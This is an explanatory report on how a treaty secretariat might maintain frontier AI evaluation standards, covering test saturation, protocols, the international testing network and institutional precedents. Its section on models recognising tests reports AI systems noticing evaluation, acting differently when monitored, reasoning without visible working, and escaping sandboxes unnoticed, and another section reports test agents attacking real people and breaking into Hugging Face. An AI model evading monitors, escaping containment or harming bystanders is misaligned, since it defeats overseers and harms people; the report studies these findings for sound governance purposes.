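# Could a treaty secretariat maintain shared frontier AI evaluation standards?

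## What would a treaty secretariat for AI tests do, and why look at WIPO, the ITU and Codex?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers run tests, called evaluations, to check these models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and for worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users. These organisations use different tasks, settings and reporting practices, so their results are often hard to compare. One proposed remedy is an international body, created by states through a treaty, that would maintain common standards for evaluations and revise them as the models improve. Its permanent staff, called the treaty secretariat, would do the daily work.

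In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined a body of this kind, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set international safety standards for advanced models, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They also saw that the main difficulty would be writing standards fast enough to keep up with AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions. It leaves some questions for later research, including whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority and how an institution should update its own mandate.

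Older treaty bodies have had to settle those matters in practice. No treaty body yet has a record of maintaining AI tests (states signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, WAICO, only in July 2026), so the evidence has to come from other fields. Most of it comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which writes food standards. Ho and colleagues looked instead to organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, best known for inspecting nuclear sites. That is a sensible precedent for policing an agreement, but keeping a technical text up to date is a different job, and it takes up much of the working year at WIPO, the ITU and Codex.

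### The parts of a treaty body

Most treaty organisations have the same basic structure. An assembly of all the member states holds final authority. It approves the budget, sets the programme of work and adopts the most important texts. A smaller council or executive committee supervises the organisation's work between assembly meetings. Expert committees, staffed by national officials and often by company engineers or scientists, negotiate the technical texts line by line. The secretariat prepares the papers, runs the meetings, maintains the databases and publishes the results.

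| Part | ITU | WIPO | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of states | Plenipotentiary Conference, every four years | General Assembly | Codex Alimentarius Commission |
| Smaller executive body | Council of 48 states | Coordination Committee | Executive Committee |
| Expert committees | Study groups | Standing committees, and expert committees under particular treaties | Subject, commodity and regional committees; task forces |
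| Permanent staff | General Secretariat and three technical bureaus | International Bureau | Codex Secretariat |

The ITU's most recent assembly, held in Doha in November 2026, suggests that member states are in charge. The 179 member states that took part made agreements that determine the organisation's work programmes, including those on AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They also elected the secretary-general, who heads the staff, with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). A separate assembly meets every four years to set the topics for technical standards, and study groups then produce the standards (ITU, 2022, *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly*).

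A secretariat has no vote in any of this, but it has influence because its staff often write the first draft and know the issues better than most delegates. States sometimes give it real powers too. WIPO's International Bureau processes international patent applications from companies and inventors, and the ITU's radio bureau examines whether planned satellite networks conform to the rules on radio frequencies. Both bureaus apply rules to particular cases, but only the members can change those rules.

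Whether a secretariat could maintain evaluation standards depends partly on how much authority states would delegate to it. A cautious arrangement would have the staff maintain the text, collect comments and call meetings. A bolder one would let them choose new test tasks when the old ones stopped being useful, under a procedure approved by members. The boldest would let them decide which results count as dangerous. Governments would probably resist that most, because it could determine whether a company on their territory may release its product.

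*International AI Institutions* uses "secretariat" more narrowly, for small bodies that help implement a single treaty, such as the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention. It classes these separately from full intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization. WIPO and the ITU are full organisations in this sense, and their staffs are larger and better funded than a new AI treaty's would probably be at the start.

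### What an evaluation standard contains

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Some evaluations measure capability (what the model can do), and others measure propensity (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). An evaluation standard is an agreed text on how to run, report and judge such tests, with four parts: test content, test protocol, reporting rules and threshold. These parts differ a good deal in how often they need changing and how much states care about them.

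A test from December 2026 has all four. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a British government department, tested whether AI models could break into a well-defended company network without help. It built a simulated network, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no planted way in, so a model has to find its own.

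**Test content** is the tasks themselves. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, described the content of Zero Energy as the network of a fictional research company. Corporate, management and research systems each have their own Windows accounts and permissions, and the protections include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The content also includes the goal, which is to recover the scrambled form of the password that controls the research systems. Content of this sort often has to stay secret because it may teach attackers something, or may enter the training data of later models, which would then have seen the answers before being tested.

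Test content also becomes too easy as models improve. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first beat the institute's earlier, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the much harder replacement.

**The test protocol** is the procedure for running the test. Here the models started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no login details, and were given only the objective. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated protection software ran on the network, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The Network defines a protocol more broadly, to include the choice of test items. Separating the protocol from the test items is useful for upkeep, because the items can change while the protocol stays the same. For example, AISI could build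 a harder network next year and keep the same starting position and the same rule on safeguards.

Testers can also make mistakes when they carry out a protocol. Zorz noted that a misconfigured router let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Two institutes could follow the same written protocol and still run different tests, so a shared standard would need a way to check how each test is set up as well as the written protocol.

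**Reporting rules** cover what the evaluator must disclose. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. A still older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A reader needs most of these details to interpret the headline. The number of runs matters because twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and two successes in two runs would tell us far less.

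In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's federal innovation department (ISED) proposes that evaluators report, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It says they should withhold whatever would help an attacker or spoil the test for future use, but may show more to trusted governments than to the public. Nothing on the list depends on a particular network or model, so reporting rules are the easiest part of a standard to write once and leave unchanged for a while.

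**The threshold** is the result at which a consequence follows, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, "High".

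Zero Energy provides fairly direct evidence on the second route. Its evidence on the first is much weaker, because it is one small simulated network with some standard Windows protections turned off and nobody defending it. However careful the protocol is, someone has to judge how much a success there should count. A treaty might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that breaks into such a network in more than half of its attempts. Every term of that rule would be open to negotiation, and the developers and governments negotiating it would know which current models it covered.

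Existing shared guidance falls well short of this. *Best Practice* mainly covers tests that a computer can grade automatically, such as multiple-choice questions. Other documents are left to cover the special problems of tests like Zero Energy, where a model acts on its own over many steps. *Best Practice* also excludes the interpretation of results.

### The three bodies, and how far the comparison holds

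European states founded the ITU, the oldest of the three, in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It is now a United Nations agency in Geneva with 194 member states. Companies and universities can join its standards branch as members and take part in the drafting. Its main technical products are Recommendations, which are not mandatory until a state writes them into national law. The ITU counts more than 6,000 in force. The ITU's constitution does make the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations binding on all member states. Under the International Telecommunication Regulations, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it "the same legal status as these Regulations".

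The ITU is a useful comparison because telecommunications also changes quickly and, as in AI, much of the expertise sits in companies. The comparison is weaker on why people comply. The ITU says its Recommendations are generally complied with despite being non-binding, partly because they guarantee that networks can connect. A manufacturer that ignores them risks selling equipment that does not work with anyone else's, but an AI developer that ignores a common test for hacking ability faces no such penalty. Its model runs just as well and may reach the market sooner.

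WIPO, also a United Nations agency in Geneva, dates from a 1967 convention. It has more than 190 member states, and industry associations, lawyers' groups and other organisations attend as observers, who can speak but not vote. It administers more than two dozen treaties on patents, trademarks, copyright and related matters, and a state is bound only by those it has joined. Members of the patent classification agreement, for instance, must mark their patents with symbols from a common scheme that sorts inventions by technical field. WIPO's technical standards for patent documents and data are mostly recommendations.

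WIPO is a useful comparison because its work on patent classification is routine. The classification constantly has to make room for new technology, and someone has to update it on schedule whether or not ministers are paying attention. A library of AI tests would need roughly the same upkeep. But the stakes in patent classification are low, since a misplaced patent only wastes a few hours of an examiner's time. AI tests also face a problem that patent classification doesn't, because developers can train a model towards a known test until a good score means very little, while inventions do not change in response to how they are classified.

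Codex is a joint commission that two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set up in the early 1960s. It has no founding treaty of its own and relies on the treaties that founded those agencies. It has nearly 190 members, including the European Union and its member countries, and food industry associations and consumer groups take part as observers. Codex Alimentarius texts include standards, guidelines, codes of practice and maximum residue limits, which set how much of a pesticide or veterinary drug may remain in food. The texts do not bind members directly, but world trade law gives governments a strong reason to follow them.

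Of everything the three bodies produce, a pesticide residue limit is the closest to a threshold for AI. Scientists assess the hazard, governments then negotiate the limit, and exporters whose goods exceed it can lose a market. But the resemblance is weaker when it comes to assessing the hazard. A pesticide's molecule stays the same, and toxicologists have long-established methods for getting from a dose in animals to a safe level for people. AI developers replace their models every few months, and nobody has an accepted method for getting from twelve successes on a simulated network to the expected damage in the real world.

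All three comparisons are limited because much of an AI test's content has to be kept secret from developers to be useful. Telecom standards, patent classifications and residue limits are useful only if the people they apply to can read them.

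## How quickly do frontier AI tests go out of date?

An AI test stays useful as long as its results separate safer models from more dangerous ones. Some of the hardest tests in use in 2026 lasted less than a year, and models beat one of them the first time anybody ran it. A perfect score is the most visible way for a test to fail, but tests also fail when answers leak into training data, when a change of tools or budget moves the score, when models recognise that they are being tested, or when dangers emerge that no existing test covers.

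### Models reach the top score

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small puzzle games, launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. To score a level, the Foundation divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall.

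In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Because the scoring squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, 70.3% is closer to human play than it looks. A model that finished every level with about 19% more moves than the human would get roughly that score.

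The Foundation's earlier tests lasted longer. It regards ARC-AGI-1 as a durable test from 2019 to 2024, about five years. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and lasted at most twenty months, since Astra had reached 95.8% on it by November 2026. The eight months for ARC-AGI-3 is a slight underestimate, because scores in the standard setup can still rise somewhat. Three tests from one organisation are also weak evidence for a trend.

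FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems from 2024, went out of date in about two years, sooner than even optimists expected. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most people did, had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September of that year, as Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Anyone who fixes a test's content has to guess how long it will stay useful, and a committee that relied on Todd's forecast would have expected to use FrontierMath well beyond 2026.

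The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated networks come closer to measuring danger directly than either of these tests, and models got through them just as fast. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It had a planted weak route and no active defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed AISI's other network, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

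AISI had warned in April that networks without defences could soon no longer be used to distinguish between the strongest models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which it expected to last. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes came between 10 and 13 November. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had several advantages: their safeguards were disabled, no one was defending the network, and a misconfigured router accidentally gave them a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models were at a disadvantage in having no internet access. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

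Zero Energy still separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, from the two Astra models, so AISI could use it to check whether another company's model has caught up with the Astra models. It can no longer show which of two models above that level is more dangerous. A regulator that only wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold can therefore keep using a test for longer than one that wants to know by how much.

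*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used tests of language models and found that nearly half showed signs of saturation, meaning that they no longer reliably distinguished the leading models. Older tests were more likely to show these signs. The paper's saturation index is exp(−g²), where g is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable.

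Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The method treats the test as if it had only 100 questions (the square root of 10,000), so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The error in the 2-point gap is then about 4 percentage points, so g is about 0.5. This gives an index of about 0.78, which falls in the "high" band.

A standards body could write such an index into its rules and automatically retire any test that passed a set value. But members could argue at length over how to weight the index. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the weight given to the number of questions, only about a fifth of the tests stayed in the same band, though the ranking of tests from least to most saturated barely changed.

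### Answers leak into training data

While checking Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green. The prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. The Foundation concluded that ARC material was well represented in what the model had learned.

A developer can spoil a test without seeing its items by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers with a program and training on the correct solutions. Keeping the real items secret then helps only if they differ enough from the published examples, which is why the Foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, but only 4 of their 60 tests were private, so that result is weak.

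Replacing an old test's items is sometimes enough to make it useful again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. In either case, only the flaws needed replacing, and new ones appear steadily.

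### Tools and budgets change the score

On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software wrapped around a model to guide how it works. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model, not the harness writer's ingenuity. That is reasonable for measuring general intelligence, but a government worried about misuse might prefer to include harnesses, since criminals can write them too.

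The token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a test, also matters. AISI researchers measured its effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens (small chunks of text) than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They also used earlier AISI data from hacking tests.

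| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. An effect of that size would explain a small part of the gap between Todd's 32% and the actual 94%.

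Repeated attempts also had a large effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best submission scored 25.2 points higher than the first when models were told after each try whether they were right, and 9.3 points higher when they were not. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a standard with a fixed budget will understate what models can do by more each year, even if the tasks stay the same. In AISI's collection of shorter hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their limit.

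Differences in setup can also leave two competent testers with results that are hard to reconcile. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concluded that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet the same model got through AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and the accidental foothold in Zero Energy probably helped the model.

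### Models recognise tests and become harder to watch

A test of how a model tends to behave works only if the model acts as it would elsewhere and the tester can see what it is doing. Both conditions are getting harder to meet. In a test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI findings reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This alone does not show that the model behaved differently, but AISI also found that some models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. New tasks in the same style would not solve this, because a model could recognise them just as easily.

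Testers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Testers learn less from reading a model's reasoning as it becomes able to work out more without writing.

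AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the episodes where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all episodes. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

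### Dangers appear that no test covers

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of its work by 1 October.

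The month before, OpenAI models undergoing safety testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats the breach as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing. AISI had meant to measure how well its agents could hack, and it learned that they would target bystanders. A body that could change its tests only at scheduled intervals would have had to keep using the old procedure until the next revision, or stop testing.

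Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release. AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. OpenAI published its own safety documentation for the model on 17 November, four days after the test ended, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

### Which parts of a standard age fastest

These problems affect the four parts of an evaluation standard differently. The time spans below are estimates from a handful of cases.

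| Part | What forces a change | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | New features of testing that readers need to know about | Several years |
| Threshold | New evidence about real-world harm, or the end of the test it refers to | Years if it describes an ability, months if it names a score |
| Test protocol | Larger budgets, new tools, models that recognise tests, accidents | About a year |
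| Test content | Top scores and leaked or imitated items | Months to about two years |

Reporting rules go out of date most slowly because they do not depend on particular tasks or models, though they occasionally need additions. For example, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report how the score changes with the budget, not just a single score. A rule written a few years ago might not have required that, but the addition would suit the next generation of models as well as the current one.

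Protocols change faster. The first FrontierMath setup allowed 100,000 tokens in 2024, testers commonly used a million by 2025, and the AISI researchers used 10 million in 2026. A protocol that fixed the token limit in 2024 would have been badly out of date within two years.

A threshold lasts longer if it describes a capability than if it specifies a score on a particular test. OpenAI's description of a model that can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target would still make sense after the Zero Energy network was retired, but a rule that set the limit at success in half of all attempts on that network would need rewriting.

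### How much of the time would a standard be informative?

A simple model shows what this ageing means for a maintainer. It has three quantities, all in months:

- L, the useful life, runs from the day the drafters fix the test's content to the day its results stop being informative.
- D, the adoption delay, runs from that same first day to formal approval.
- R, the revision interval, is the time between one approved edition and the next.

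An edition takes effect D months into its useful life, so it has L − D months left. It stays in force for R months. The share of that time in which it is informative is

**max(0, min(L − D, R)) / R**

The "min" caps an edition's informative time in force at its total time in force, and the "max" keeps the share from falling below zero.

Suppose a test stays informative for L = 9 months after its content is settled. This is about right for ARC-AGI-3, since the Foundation must have settled the games some time before launch. If approval takes 2 months from that point and a new edition is approved every 12 months, the standard is informative for 7 months out of 12, or about 58% of the time. If approval takes 36 months, the standard is never informative, because the test stopped being informative 27 months before approval.

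More frequent revision would fix the first case but not the second. A new edition every 7 months would always be informative with a two-month delay, but even monthly editions would be out of date when published with a three-year delay. The same three-year delay would have been tolerable for a test like ARC-AGI-1. If L is 60 months, a 36-month delay leaves 24 months of useful life, which is enough to cover a 12-month interval between editions.

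The model assumes that a test is fully informative until a certain day and useless afterwards. Real tests become less useful gradually, and Zero Energy still works for checking weaker AI models. The model also assumes that all the content in an edition ages together, that L is the same for every edition, and that the next edition is always ready on time. The last assumption is hard to meet when a single network takes five months to build. Even if members approved each new network immediately, one team working on one network at a time could not replace it much more than twice a year.

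The model also treats L and D as independent, although a long approval process could shorten a test's life if many people saw the tasks along the way. It treats a stale test as merely uninformative, but a low score from an outdated protocol could do more harm than no score by making a dangerous AI system look safe.

The formula works best when applied to each part of a standard separately. If reporting rules stay useful for five years, a body that takes three years to approve them and revises them annually would always have informative rules in force, but its test content, at L = 9, would never be informative.

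## Who maintains AI evaluation methods now?

Nobody maintains a common set of frontier AI tests. Organisations maintain the tests they build, as AISI does with Zero Energy and the ARC Prize Foundation does with its puzzle games. Governments share methods for running tests, mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which has ten members and no treaty. A treaty secretariat could take over that work or serve as permanent staff for the Network's member institutes. Formal standards organisations also write rules for testing AI, though mostly not for frontier models. WAICO's founding agreement tasks it with aligning technical standards.

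### A network without a treaty

The US government launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Their mission statement describes it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US measurement and standards agency. The members chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. They left governance and the frequency of meetings for later discussion.

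In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the Network's members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a way to help the science of testing keep up with the technology.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions went on. It also wants testing practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Delegates to treaty bodies advocate for their governments too. But a treaty normally sets out what happens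 when members cannot agree, while the Network depends only on its members' willingness to keep working together.

### What the joint tests found

The members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve their testing methods and not to rate particular models.

In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on three public tests. They knew that some of the tests were probably too easy, but this did not matter for checking their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their scores differed by more than five percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and how much they let the model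 write.

After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% (±0.5). The UK's score of 94.8% (±0.6) was still outside the US margin of error, perhaps because the UK team used different worked examples in its prompts.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US wrote more detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80 on this test, only the American team would have reported that the model met it.

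The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts and used AI models to grade the answers. Human reviewers found mistakes in the automatic grading, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may be available. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that reviewers could interpret the same answer differently, even with detailed grading guides.

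The second exercise also included hacking tasks. Members agreed on the prompts before starting, which made the review faster than in November. The UK ran all the main hacking tests, including a set that France had developed for its own use. This is a small precedent for one government running another's unpublished tests, though the model was openly available and the exercise was about method.

The third exercise was the largest and tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Members published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two AI models graded how safely the agents behaved, and they disagreed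 with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. The AI graders were more lenient in most languages.

The agents also did poorly. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that involved only conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of hacking tasks. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The members therefore advised testers to find the point at which more tokens stop helping and to set the limit beyond it (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). This advice is still usable because it describes how to find a limit. A fixed limit of 5 million would have gone out of date quickly, because the models in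 McFadyen and colleagues' work were still improving at ten times that budget.

Faults in the simulated computers also affected between 13% and 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Someone has to read the transcripts to find such errors.

The US is not among the nine participants UK AISI lists for the third exercise. The other members could go ahead because they did not need a quorum or American approval. Small groups can also follow up a result by themselves. After the third exercise showed that agents sometimes mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them, Singapore and South Korea ran a joint test of that problem (Singapore AISI, 2026). A secretariat would need to preserve this freedom, since requiring all members to approve every joint test would slow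 down the part of the Network that seems to work best.

### What the members have agreed on paper

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement that few experienced testers would dispute. They agreed that testers should state the purpose of a test before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the results for errors and report how uncertain those results are. Testers should also match each test's conditions to its purpose, report each test separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

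The members could not settle five other matters, which are set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- what information to share and what to withhold
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them
- whether tests should rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
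- how flexible a report template should be

By July, individual members had published papers on the first three. Canada's is the ISED paper on disclosure. France's advises testers to start by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. Singapore's covers building realistic test environments and choosing measures that reflect both the result and how the system reached it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists no papers on risk models or report templates. A treaty would need both, because negotiators cannot justify a threshold without some account of the harm it is meant to prevent, and governments cannot easily compare reports with different contents.

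The Network released its *Best Practice* guide at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, twenty months after the Network's founding but only about seven months after the San Diego talks. The guide's bibliography includes a Singaporean framework dated 20 May 2026, so the drafters were still changing at least the references then, and approval took roughly two months at most. That would make D about 2 in the formula above, which is fast enough even for test content with a useful life of nine months. But the guide contains no test content, and no government has to follow it, so the members had less reason to argue over it than they would over a treaty standard.

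| Part of a standard | What the guide covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Model version, provider, settings, safeguards, uncertainty, full logs | A common report template |
| Test protocol | Consistent scoring, separate items for tuning and final testing, repeated trials | Fixed budgets, number of trials, most of the special problems of agents |
| Test content | How to choose among existing tests | Which tests to use, how to build new ones |
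| Threshold | Nothing | How to interpret a result |

The reporting guidance is the most complete part. Besides the items in the table, testers should report whether the model remarked that it was being tested and how that might affect the result. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected, which would help outside readers see whether a team had tried hard to bring out the model's abilities or had stopped at the first low score.

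The guide's most specific rule on protocol is to tune prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. Testers often adjust the prompt to get the best out of a model, and doing this on the scored questions makes the score misleading. The guide suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and they leave few questions for the final score when a test is small. If 25 questions remain from a set of 100 and the model gets about half right, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. A test with a single task, such as Zero Energy, cannot be divided in this way.

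Under the guide, testers should always score different models by the same criteria, but they may vary prompts and settings to suit the model and the purpose of the test. This is sensible because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. But it also means the three teams in the 2024 SQuAD exercise could all follow the guide and still report scores between 73 and 83. A treaty that attached consequences to a score would have to be stricter, so its members would have to revise it more often.

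*Best Practice* directs testers to existing public tests and advises them to check that the tests are not saturated, that the answers have not leaked, and that the tests clearly relate to the ability they want to measure. It also recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes when a test's design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts something, and the third when someone fixes an error. A treaty body could use the same scheme to divide authority. For example, its staff might fix errors and replace leaked items on their own, while the members kept control of the design.

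The guide builds on a draft by one member, the United States. Its principles for designing a protocol come from NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated tests, and NIST wrote that the February points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. There is nothing improper about this, since the United States had a detailed text ready and other members were free to change it. A treaty secretariat with good technical staff could write the first draft itself, so the result would depend less on whichever government had done the most work beforehand.

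The members plan to work on agents next. This subject is more urgent because the hacking tests on which models did best in 2026 were tests of agents.

### Formal standards committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for computing. Their members are national standards bodies, and neither organisation is based on a treaty. They created a joint subcommittee for AI in 2017. In November 2020 they published guidelines on testing AI-based systems (TR 29119-11). In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they published a specification for measuring how well machine-learning models sort things into categories (TS 4213). The specification is still useful for software that sorts images or detects fraud, but it was not written to test models that can break into a network.

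Europe's equivalent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards to support the EU's AI Act, on topics such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they would not have provided tests for frontier models even if they had been finished on time.

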